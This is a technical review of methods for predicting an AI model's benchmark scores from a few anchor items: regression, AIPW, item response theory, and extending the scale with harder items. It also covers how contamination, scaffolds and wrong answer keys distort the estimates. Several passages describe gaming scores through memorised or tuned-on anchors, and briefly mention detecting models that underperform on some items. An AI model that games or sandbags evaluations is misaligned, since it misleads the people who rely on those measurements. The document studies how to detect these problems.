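| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
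| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW, a corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, regression on a random sample cut the error by 37% on average across the benchmarks. The regression is fitted on the reference models to convert the 50 answers into a full score, with a separate weight for each item. Choosing the best of 10,000 samples improved the predictions only slightly, so the prediction step mattered much more than the choice of items. The regression was also much faster to fit than gp-IRT, taking 0.02 seconds on ImageNet instead of 29 minutes.

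For stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the reference models' true scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average of 50 random items has a sampling error of about 7 points. Differences between the models' sample averages are then partly luck, so the best linear prediction rises only 0.67 points for each point of sample average. A model similar to the reference models that averages 45% on the sample gets a sensible prediction of 43%. But a new model whose true score and sample average are both 80% gets 40 + 0.67 × 40, or 67%, because the regression applies a correction for luck that was fitted to weaker models.

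The item response methods held up much better. Their formula doesn't tie θ to the reference models' average unless the evaluator adds a prior, and gp-IRT also mixes in the anchor average. On stronger models, gp-IRT's error was 4.7 points, practically the same as the plain average's 4.6. But the response model no longer helped, and with more anchors it increased the error. With 200 anchors, gp-IRT was off by 2.5 points and the plain average by 2.0.

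Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmark prediction fails at the frontier, where evaluators need it most. This is right about regression but too broad for gp-IRT, which lost its advantage over the plain average but did not become much worse than it. They also write that randomly sampling twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar models. Their own averages contradict this, since regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average of 100 items.

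The extrapolation test is also harsher than many real cases because it omits models between the 50th and 70th percentiles, which leaves a gap between the best reference model and the weakest new one. A new release may be only slightly better than the best model already on the scale. On ImageNet, when all the reference models scored below 80%, regression still beat the plain average for new models below 80%, but it got worse as their scores rose above that level.

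### The corrected estimator

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat the plain average for stronger models, which it did on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It starts from the plain average and corrects it for the luck of the draw:

1. Give the new model n randomly chosen anchors from the benchmark's N items.
2. Fit a regression for this one model that predicts its result on an item from the reference models' results on the same item. The anchors are the training data.
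3. Use the regression to calculate a predicted result, ŝ, for every item in the benchmark.
4. Compare the average prediction for the unseen items with the average prediction for the anchors, and adjust the plain average by the difference:

AIPW = (anchor average) + ((N − n) / N) × (average ŝ on unseen items − average ŝ on anchors)

Suppose a new model solves 40 of 50 anchors, or 80%, from a benchmark of 1,000 items. The predictions average 80% on the anchors and 76% on the other 950 items, which suggests that the anchors are slightly too easy. The estimate is 80 + 0.95 × (76 − 80), or 76.2%. If every prediction were 10 points lower, the difference would still be −4 and the estimate would not change.

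AIPW remains reliable because of this cancellation. The regression may be badly wrong about a model unlike any before it, but because the anchors are a random sample, its average error on them should be close to its average error on the other items. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches the true score even if the regression is poor. Anchors chosen by clustering or adaptive testing do not have this guarantee.

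A Rasch model with random anchors already has the same protection. Its predicted average on the anchors equals the observed average, so replacing ŝ with the model's probabilities gives exactly the p-IRT prediction. This does not hold for the two-parameter and multidimensional models. The versions of p-IRT and gp-IRT in the comparison also used clustered anchors, not random ones.

The gains depend on how well the regression predicts individual items. If predictions and results correlate at ρ across items, AIPW removes up to ρ² / (1 + n/N) of the plain average's variance. With ρ = 0.5 and a small sample from a large benchmark, the maximum reduction is 25%, which lowers the typical error by 13%.

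| Anchors | Reduction in error, similar models | Reduction in error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 13% |
| 100 | 28% | 11% |
| 200 | 12% | 2% |

The gains shrink further down the table because many of the benchmarks are small, so n/N grows quickly as anchors are added. In the smallest benchmark, 200 anchors leave only 77 items to predict. Even the 13% gain is only about what an evaluator would get by running 65 random anchors instead of 50.

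### Similarity and level

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of similarity between new and reference models. Their measure takes the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and corrects it for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a new model solves 80% of the items and a reference model solves 60%, they would agree on 56% by chance. If they actually agree on 78%, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.5. Averaging the similarities over all the reference models gives one number for the new model.

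For regression on a random sample, the correlation between this similarity and the size of the error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, so less similar models tended to have larger errors, though the relationship is loose. The error of the plain average showed no clear pattern. AIPW also did worse on dissimilar models, because the regression inside it predicts their answers less well. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images was more accurate on average across models than the plain average of 100 images, but less accurate for the least similar models.

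However, the measure counts a stronger model as dissimilar simply because it is stronger, even if it finds the same items hard. Models that score 80% and 60% can agree on at most 80% of the items, even when the stronger one solves every item that the weaker one solves. This limits their similarity to 0.55. If the weaker model scores 40%, the limit is 0.29.

A separate test on new model families helps to tell these apart. Bowyer and colleagues ran both this test and an extrapolation test in a study of better regression methods.

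### Regression on selected items

Bowyer and colleagues choose anchors with an algorithm called mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance). It selects items whose results reveal much about a model's benchmark score but are hard to predict from the results of other anchors. Both properties are measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

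1. Start with the item that has the highest mutual information with the benchmark score across the reference models.
2. For each remaining item, divide its mutual information with the score by its average mutual information with the anchors chosen so far.
3. Add the item with the highest ratio, and repeat until the set is full.

An item with a relevance of 0.30 and a redundancy of 0.10 has a ratio of 3, so it ranks below an item with a relevance of 0.25 and a redundancy of 0.05, which has a ratio of 5.

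Kernel ridge regression then predicts the score. Ordinary ridge regression gives each anchor a weight and penalises large weights, which keeps the fit stable when there are more anchors than reference models. The kernel version also allows for pairs, so that solving two particular anchors together can count for more, or less, than the sum of the two. Fifty anchors form 1,225 pairs. The method avoids estimating all those weights separately by comparing whole models instead, with the formula

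K = (number of anchors both models solved + 1)²

The prediction is a weighted sum of the new model's K values with each of the reference models.

The main comparison used 30 reference models and 10% of the items in each of seven leaderboard benchmarks, or between 54 and about 1,200 anchors per benchmark. To test extrapolation, the researchers drew the reference models from the bottom 70% or bottom 50% of models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. For the family test, they removed every member of one family, such as Qwen or Llama, from the reference models and predicted that family's scores. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points, weighted so that benchmarks with widely spread scores count less.

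| Method | Similar models | Top 30%, references from bottom 70% | Top 30%, references from bottom 50% | New family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR and kernel ridge regression | 1.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The last column covers six of the seven benchmarks, but on those six the errors for similar models were almost the same as in the first column.

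For similar models, mRMR with kernel ridge regression was the best method and also ranked the fewest pairs of models in the wrong order. Part of the gain comes from the regression alone, because it also improved predictions from anchors chosen by the older clustering methods. With very few reference models, gp-IRT had smaller errors because mRMR could not identify the informative items.

The regression's error hardly changed when the new model came from a new family. When the new model was stronger than the references, the error was seven times as large with references from the weakest half of the models, and five times as large with references from the weakest 70%. This suggests that extrapolation is difficult mainly because the new model is stronger, not because it has a different developer. However, developers of open models often use similar training data and methods, so the families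 in this test have much in common, and the regression could still predict poorly for a truly unusual model.

When errors scatter evenly around zero, the root-mean-square error is typically about 25% larger than the mean absolute error, as it was here for similar models. In the harder extrapolation test, it was only 8% larger for mRMR (11.4 against 10.5 points). This suggests that most predictions were wrong by a similar amount in the same direction, as we would expect from a regression that pulls predictions for strong models towards the reference average.

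The ranking also got worse. The share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 8% to 24% with mRMR and from 10% to 13% with gp-IRT, while it stayed at about 12% for the plain average. The errors must have differed between models, since a uniform error would not have changed the order. Saturation is a likely cause, because mRMR favours items of medium difficulty for the reference models, and a much stronger model solves nearly all of those. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their anchor sets for models much stronger or weaker than the references.

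As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the item response method lost far less accuracy than regression. The plain average had a smaller error than gp-IRT in both extrapolation tests, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so it is unclear which is better. AIPW's lead over the plain average is equally uncertain.

### Predicting new families from cached answers

A third approach compares what the models wrote, not just whether it was right. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) turn each answer into an embedding, calculate how far apart any two models' answers are, and use these distances to place all the models on an eight-dimensional map. They then fit a linear regression that relates positions on the map to known benchmark scores. To predict a new model's score, the evaluator finds its position from its answers to a few questions,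 which do not need to be graded, and applies the regression.

They tested the method on four tasks from a light version of HELM with up to 95 models. As in the family test above, they fit the regression without any relatives of the model being predicted. The table shows the mean absolute error in points on two of the tasks, over 1,024 random sets of questions.

| Method | MedQA, 4 questions | MedQA, 64 questions | MATH, 4 questions | MATH, 64 questions |
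|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the reference models | 13.1 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| Plain average of the new model's answers | 17.7 | 4.3 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
| Rasch model | 15.5 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 3.1 |
| Cached answers | 9.7 | 3.9 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Cached answers and Rasch combined | 9.6 | 3.2 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

With four questions, cached answers gave much better predictions than the plain average or the Rasch model. Those predictions were still not very accurate, and on MedQA a guess that ignored the new model was only about 3 points worse. With 64 questions, the Rasch model was slightly more accurate than cached answers on MedQA and more than twice as accurate on MATH. It was also more accurate than the plain average on both tasks at every set size, but it failed on a translation task that scores answers on a continuous scale instead of marking them right or wrong.

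These results support interpolation across families, but they do not test extrapolation, because when one developer's strongest models are left out, other developers' strong models remain among the references. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction based on the nearest model on the map can never exceed the best reference score. They reply that most evaluators are testing non-frontier models or checking that a change has not made a model worse. That is a fair defence of the method for those uses, but it does not cover frontier models.

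### Why an extendable scale could help

In all the comparisons so far, the task is to predict a new model's score on a fixed benchmark. An item response model has no clear advantage over a plain average at this task when the new model is stronger than the reference models. But once models saturate a benchmark, their exact scores on it are of little use, and evaluators move to a harder one.

A regression trained on one benchmark predicts a model's score on that benchmark from its answers to certain items. If evaluators add harder items, they must retrain the regression, and its old and new outputs are percentages on different tests. With an item response model, evaluators can use fixed-parameter calibration to put the harder items on the existing scale, which keeps the new model's θ comparable with those of older models. A plain average, with or without the AIPW correction, also can't predict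 how the new model will do on the harder items until the model has attempted some of them.

Extending the scale to harder items requires models that sometimes solve them. A reference model with θ = 2 has an 18% chance of solving a Rasch item of difficulty 3.5, so 30 such models would give about five successes, enough for a rough estimate. On an item of difficulty 6, each model's chance is 2%, and more likely than not, none of the 30 would solve it. Evaluators can therefore extend the scale by a unit or two at a time, and have to wait for stronger models before going further.

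### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* presents Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which generates the harder items automatically. It uses a separate Rasch scale for each of four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones that look dangerous, following instructions with several constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user's false claims. Nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters serve as references, and each attempts every item 40 times.

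An item consists of a basic request and up to three "skills" that make it harder, such as a role-play, a length limit or a persuasive objection. The anchors are the 183 to 416 items per scale on which at least one reference model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. A new model goes through the following steps:

1. It takes an adaptive test on the anchors, whose difficulties stay fixed.
2. If its θ lies outside the reference models' range, a search program combines requests and skills into new items and tries them on the model. Each item earns a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the model's success rate. An item it passes half the time earns 1, and one it passes 90% of the time earns 0.2. The program tries more of whatever has earned high rewards.
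3. Once there are about 50 items near an even chance, the nine reference models attempt them too. Their results give the new items' difficulties on the old scale.
4. The new model's θ is estimated again from the old and new items together.

The repeated attempts make step 3 possible. On the scale for refusing harmful requests, the best reference model has θ = 1.05 and one new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, has θ of about 3.3. On an item at the new model's level, the best reference model should succeed about 10% of the time, or 4 times in 40 attempts. With only one attempt per model, all nine reference models would usually fail, and the item's difficulty could not be determined.

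The search worked reasonably well in tests that treated the reference models as new models. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items. However, the Rasch model fit individual items poorly. Its predicted success rates typically differed from the observed rates by 14 to 34 percentage points, while chance variation over 40 attempts would account for about 8.

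The extension test used five new models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from families not represented among the reference models. Of the 20 combinations of model and scale, seven lay outside the range, and the paper reports a completed extension for six of them. Falcon-H1R-7B was above the range on one kind of refusal and below it on the other. The table gives the estimates of θ before and after adding the new items, using either all the anchors or only those from the adaptive test.

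| Model and behaviour | Before, all anchors | Before, adaptive | After, all anchors | After, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | 3.60 | 4.91 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | 2.19 | 2.76 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.79 | 2.01 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmless requests | −2.20 | −1.81 | −2.22 | −2.34 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, constraints | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
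| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, false claims | 3.13 | 1.78 | 2.96 | 2.35 |

If the scale works beyond its old range, both sets of anchors should give the same θ. The average gap between the two estimates fell from 0.68 to 0.31 when the new items were added, and shrank in five of the six cases, which is some evidence that the extension helps. In three cases, though, the estimate from all the anchors moved by less than 0.1, so the old anchors were already enough.

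The gaps that remain after extension are far larger than the reported standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05. The two estimates differ by 0.54 for phi-4 and by 0.61 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on false claims. The standard errors are too small because they leave out calibration error and count all 40 attempts at an item as independent evidence.

The experiment also did not test whether the new models' positions on the scale predict their results on items they have not attempted. None of the new models is near the frontier. They exceeded the references mostly in how reliably they refuse or resist pressure, which a small model can learn, and only one extension concerned a capability. Difficult problems in science or software are harder to generate because someone has to be able to check the answers.

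### How to test an extension

In a convincing test, evaluators would calibrate the old anchors and a set of harder items on models released before a certain date, then freeze all the difficulties. When a stronger model came out, they would first run it on the old anchors alone and publish a predicted score for the harder items, with an interval. Only then would they run the model on the harder items. Evaluators could do an easier version with existing leaderboards by leaving the strongest models out of the calibration.

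The natural baseline is the new model's average score on a small random sample of the harder items. If the old anchors predict the model's score as accurately as, say, 50 of the harder items would, the common scale saves the evaluator from running those 50. Over many models, about 95% of the 95% intervals should also contain the true score. The test would have to cover several generations of models, not just one forecast, because errors can accumulate as the scale grows.

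The evaluators could then recalibrate the harder items with the stronger models included and compare the new difficulties with the frozen ones. Suppose two items had frozen difficulties of 3 and 5, and the new estimates are 3 and 4. The old calibration placed the items too far apart, so it gave a model with θ = 4 a 27% chance on the harder item instead of 50%. A consistent pattern of such gaps would show that the scale does not extend linearly, even if it ranks every item correctly.

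## When items behave differently for the new model

The fifth assumption is parameter invariance, which means that an item's difficulty and discrimination are the same for the new model as for the reference models. When it fails, two AI models of equal ability have different chances of solving the same item. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. In the Rasch model, we can describe it by adding a shift, δ, for one AI model on one item:

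P = σ(θ − b + δ)

If δ = 1, the item is one unit easier for that model than its fitted difficulty implies. A model with θ = 0 then has a 50% chance of answering an item with b = 1 correctly, instead of 27%.

Small shifts on the anchors change the estimated ability by roughly their average, weighted by each anchor's Fisher information I:

change in θ ≈ Σ(I × δ) / ΣI

Shifts in opposite directions therefore tend to cancel. If every anchor has the same shift, the estimate changes by exactly that amount, and the answers look like those of a model with a different ability. As with a faulty link between scales, the predictions are then right only if the items being predicted have the same shift.

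An item shows differential item functioning when models matched on every ability in the response model still differ in their chances of answering it correctly. Low ability alone doesn't produce this difference, because a weak model fails more items but at the rates the formula predicts. The mathematics specialist failed law questions because its legal ability was low, and a response model with a second ability can describe that, given some law anchors. An item can therefore show differential item functioning under one response model but not under a richer one.

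### One memorised anchor

In the five-anchor example, the new model solved the three easiest anchors and its estimated ability was 0.59. Suppose it had memorised the answer to the hardest anchor (b = 2) during training. It would then solve four of the five anchors, and the estimate would rise to 1.93. The predictions for the five unseen items would change as follows.

| Difficulty of unseen item | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Average |
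|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three anchors correct, θ = 0.59 | 89% | 75% | 52% | 29% | 13% | 52% |
| Four anchors correct, θ = 1.93 | 97% | 92% | 81% | 60% | 36% | 73% |

The answers hardly look suspicious. The model failed the anchor with b = 1 and solved the one with b = 2, but the reverse is only 2.7 times as probable. In a two-parameter model, the error caused by memorisation also depends on the memorised item's discrimination. If the hardest anchor had a = 2, memorising it would raise the estimate from 0.68 to 2.35.

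With 50 anchors, ten at each difficulty, one memorised answer raises the estimate only from 0.59 to 0.71. But adding anchors does not help if the same share of them has leaked. If the model memorised the answers to five of the 20 anchors it would otherwise have failed, the estimate rises to 1.21. With 500 anchors and 50 memorised answers, the estimate is still 1.21, and the calculated 95% interval narrows to between 0.99 and 1.44, which excludes the true ability.

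### Anchors seen in training

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treat a leaked question as an anchor whose parameters no longer hold. They measure the shift by comparing a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases that test the same skill. A model that has memorised the original wording should do better on the originals.

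They first tried this on Llama-2 models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. Fine-tuning on the test set widened the gap between scores on the originals and the paraphrases by an average of 19 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the legitimate training questions left it almost unchanged. These figures are relative to the clean base model. That correction is essential because the HellaSwag paraphrases were harder, and even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals.

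Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models twice, once by their answers to the originals and once by their answers to the paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an unusual advantage that a second set of newly written questions confirmed. The largest was 16 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, although it was 6 points on the new questions.

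This is reassuring about rankings, at least for models from 2024 and earlier, but the anchor method predicts scores. By design, the comparison cannot detect contamination that affects all models equally, which still causes errors in predicted scores. If all the reference models had memorised the anchors, the fitted difficulties would be too low, so a new model that had never seen the anchors would get too low an ability estimate. Its predicted scores on fresh items would also be too low.

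The effect is also unlikely to be the same for all models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports results from dozens of language models trained on data with different numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, and larger models gained more from the same number. A new model that is larger than the reference models could therefore benefit more from the same leak.

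Searching the training data doesn't show how large the shift is. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can memorise a question without using the stored answer. Conversely, *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies still leaves paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions, which can also lead a model to the answer.

### Scaffolds, tools and token budgets

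Parameter invariance still holds if a better scaffold makes every task easier by the same amount. The scaffold then raises the ability of the whole system, and the predictions remain valid for that system. The effect can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites success rates of 33% and 62% for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SWE-bench Verified, depending on how much effort went into getting good performance out of it. If all the tasks were equally difficult, the gap would be 1.2 units of θ. Ge and colleagues account for such differences with a separate scaffold ability.

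It does not account for a scaffold that helps with some tasks and hinders others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. Reliability was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58). The paper also found that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. θ then stays about the same, but the predictions for individual tasks become wrong.

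Small tests give only a rough estimate of these effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average result on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 27 points, but the noise in a single run was about 13 points.

A token budget mainly affects long tasks. Suppose the third anchor in the five-anchor example, with b = 0, is a long task, and the new model reaches its token limit before finishing. It solves only two of five, and its estimated ability falls from 0.59 to −0.59. On a short task with b = 0.5, where the limit doesn't matter, its predicted chance of success drops from 52% to 25%. A missing tool has a similar effect, since an agent without a browser will fail a web task whatever its θ. The evaluator should run the new model with the tools and budget used for calibration, or recalibrate the items for the new conditions.

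### Wording and language

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before they interpret a score, because different statistical models measure different things. To illustrate, they gave seven small open models eight language tasks, each in its original wording and in 20 variations. Average accuracy on the original wording and on the variations differed by up to 15 points, and which was higher depended on the model and the task. The gaps were generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, roughly 0 to 8 points on a film recommendation task.

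If a model has a 50% chance of answering each anchor correctly, a 15-point change in accuracy corresponds to about 0.6 units of θ. The estimate could be wrong by that much if the evaluator reworded the anchors after calibration. Even if the wording is unchanged, it may affect the new model's accuracy differently from that of the reference models. Averaging over several wordings reduces the problem, but the evaluator would have to calibrate the items by averaging over wordings too.

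Jo and Wilson also found that equal accuracy can give different estimates of ability, θ. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks but had a lower θ on the sarcasm task, which had easier questions. This comparison is only meaningful if both tasks are on one scale. When two models have equal accuracy on the same items, any difference in their θ depends on the fitted discriminations. In the earlier two-parameter example, two models each solved three of five anchors but had abilities of 0.44 and 1.11. If the anchor fitted with a = 2 actually had a = 1 for these two models, both abilities would be 0.59.

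Items can also behave differently after translation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fitted separate item parameters for each language, using about 100 models. On a set of mathematical word problems, the rank correlation between item difficulties was 0.72 for German and Russian but 0.19 for French and Telugu. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, about 48% of these problems and 32% of the items in a multilingual version of MMLU differed in difficulty from their English versions. Discriminations were even less stable, with an average correlation of about 0.10 between languages. An evaluator testing a model in Swahili therefore can't simply reuse the English parameters.

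### Wrong answer keys

If an answer key is wrong, it was usually wrong during calibration as well, so the fitted parameters already reflect the error. But those parameters predict poorly when the new model is stronger than the reference models. Suppose the key to a four-option question marks a wrong option as correct, and reference models with θ = 0 choose that option 20% of the time. The Rasch model gives the item a difficulty of about 1.4 and predicts that a model with θ = 3 has an 83% chance of being marked correct. Such a model will nearly always choose the right answer and get no credit for it. Every anchor like this lowers the estimated ability of a strong model.

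Negative discrimination is a warning sign because it means stronger models do worse on the item. In *Position*, which calls for developers and evaluators to publish results for individual items, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found far fewer items with low or negative discrimination in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. Some remained even though experts had reviewed the questions.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong keys among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. Their method has three steps:

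1. Estimate the models' abilities from items on which stronger models tend to do better.
2. With these abilities fixed, fit two curves to each item. In one, agreement with the key approaches 100% as ability rises. In the other, it approaches zero.
3. Rank the items by how much better the second curve fits.

Among the 200 highest-ranked items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 made these judgments after reading other models' arguments for and against each key, so they are not fully independent of the models whose disagreement the method relies on. A much simpler rule, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%. The method also needs a fairly large group of models. With 114 models, 98% of the top 100 items had wrong keys, compared with 85% with 15 models.

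The method also flagged some difficult questions as suspicious. It selected the second curve for six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, whose expert-written answer keys Land and Bikel assume to be correct. On these items, weak models guessed and strong models chose the same plausible wrong answer. Removing such items automatically would raise strong models' estimated abilities by dropping some of the questions they get wrong, so someone has to read the flagged questions before deleting them.

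A model that works out the answers should disagree with wrong answer keys, so agreement with them can also reveal contamination. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the keys their method had flagged on preference benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. The Skywork model may have seen the benchmark data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, and its answers alone cannot show which.

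### Families with their own patterns of error

Models with the same overall score can differ in what they get wrong. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers on 5,761 reasoning items, but one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction.

Some differences are unrelated to the skill the benchmark is supposed to test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues analysed 1,000 deduction puzzles that ask which animal a character is afraid of. The puzzles fell into three clusters, largely according to the correct answer, apparently because models differed in how readily they named particular animals. A model that tends to answer "wolf" will do better on the wolf puzzles than their parameters imply, and worse on the mouse puzzles. If the anchors contain the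 same mix of answers as the benchmark, these shifts largely cancel in the predicted score, but not in the predictions for individual items.

### Four ways to check the anchors

An evaluator can look for such problems in the new model's answers. Suppose there are 50 anchors, ten at each of five difficulties, and the model has memorised the ten hardest. The table compares the model's results with those expected at the ability estimated from them, and with the results of a model that has an equal advantage on every anchor.

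| Anchors solved, by difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 30 | 0.59 |
| Ten hardest memorised | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 1.62 |
| Expected at θ = 1.62 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 38 | 1.62 |
| Equal advantage everywhere | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 38 | 1.62 |

The first check compares the answer pattern with the one θ predicts. A common measure is

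l_z = (log-likelihood of the answers − its expected value) / its standard deviation

The expected value and standard deviation are those for a model with the estimated θ. The memorised anchors give an l_z of −3.4, which is very unusual, but the equal advantage gives about 0, so the check misses it. In the original example with five anchors and one memorised answer, l_z is only −0.2. Similarly, a pattern check can detect a model that underperforms on some items, but it can't distinguish a uniform drop from lower ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also assume this in their audit tests.

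The usual cutoffs for a low l_z are inaccurate when θ is itself an estimate. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites a 2001 proof that l_z does not follow a standard normal distribution in that case. To find a suitable cutoff, the evaluator can simulate answers from the response model and re-estimate θ for each simulated set. Weak models may also fail the check without any leak. On medical benchmarks, *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found more anomalous patterns among low-ability models than among stronger ones.

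The second check estimates θ separately from two parts of the anchor set. In the example, the 20 easiest anchors give 0.32 and the 20 hardest give 2.40, a difference of about 2.6 times its standard error. A random split would not have revealed this difference, because each half would contain about five memorised items. The evaluator therefore has to split the anchors by the suspected cause, for example into public and private items or short and long tasks. The check cannot detect a cause that affects both parts equally.

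For the third check, the evaluator compares an item's difficulty between groups of models with similar abilities. Suppose that in one ability band, eight of ten models from one developer solve an item, but only four of ten from another do. The odds of solving it are 4 and 0.67, a ratio of 6. In the Rasch model, the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 1.8, is the difference in the item's difficulty between the two groups. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines such ratios over several bands.

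Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied this method to HarmBench, using 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. When they matched the models on a single refusal ability, 13 of 398 items behaved differently for the two developers' models. When they instead matched the models separately on direct requests, requests within a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one item still did. Many of the 13 differences may therefore have arisen because the items measure several abilities, not because they are faulty. However, the narrower abilities were estimated from the same items, so matching on them could also have hidden real differences between the developers' models.

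The study also shows how differential item functioning differs from a gap in ability. Closed models scored 78% on average and open ones 51%, yet Stewart and colleagues found no item that worked differently for the two groups once they were matched on ability. The check's main weakness is that it needs several models in each group, so it can't show whether an item works differently for one new model with no relatives. It can also easily miss moderate shifts with groups as small as 11.

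The fourth and most direct check is to set aside some calibrated items that are not anchors, predict the new model's results on them, and only then run the model. Suppose there are 50 such items, ten at each of the five unseen difficulties from the earlier table. If the model has memorised the ten hardest anchors, we would predict 34 successes, but a model whose true ability is 0.59 should get about 26. The gap is about twice the standard error of the prediction. This check can also detect an equal advantage on all the anchors, which the pattern and the split miss. It fails if the set-aside items have leaked too, and a poor prediction does not show why it was poor.

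### Replacing anchors without losing the scale

Developers may be tempted to train on a fixed, public anchor set because each anchor stands for many other items. Suppose 100 representative Rasch anchors are used to predict a model's score on the 14,000 items of MMLU. If the developer trains the model on ten anchors it would otherwise fail, its predicted score rises by about 10 points, although its true score rises by only 0.07 points.

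Developers can cause a similar problem without training on the anchors. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares repeated efforts to improve on a popular benchmark to the repeated use of a validation set, which leads to overfitting. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model on 100 anchors and releases the one with the highest score. If each version has a true solve rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the released version's score will be on average about 9 points above its true solve rate.

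Keeping the anchors private helps, but outsiders then can't check the items, and a model's developer may still see them when the evaluator runs the tests through the developer's servers. The evaluator can also replace some of the anchors regularly and use the remaining ones to link the new anchors to the old scale, as in fixed-parameter calibration. Replacing more anchors at once removes more leaked items but makes the link less precise. Suppose an anchor's difficulty typically shifts by 0.5 units between the old and the new reference models, independently of the other anchors. These shifts add an error of about 0.08 units to the link if the evaluator keeps 40 of 50 anchors, and about 0.16 if the evaluator keeps only ten.

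Leaked anchors can also distort the difficulty estimates of new anchors. Suppose leaks have made the remaining anchors 0.3 units easier for recent models. These models' estimated abilities will then be 0.3 units too high, and so will the difficulties of new items calibrated on them. Any later model tested on the new anchors will seem 0.3 units more capable than it is, even if it has never seen a leaked question, and a chart of capabilities over time would show this error as progress.

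To avoid this, the evaluator can remove suspicious anchors and estimate the abilities again, repeating until no more anchors stand out. Xiao and Cheng describe this as the standard remedy in psychometrics. It works only if most anchors are sound. If 40 of 50 have leaked, the ten clean ones look unusually hard, and the procedure may remove those instead.

A safer way is to calibrate the new anchors on models released before the old anchors became public. Open models remain available for this, but companies often withdraw older models that run only on their servers. If models that old fail nearly all the items that suit a current frontier model, their results can't be used to estimate how difficult those items are.
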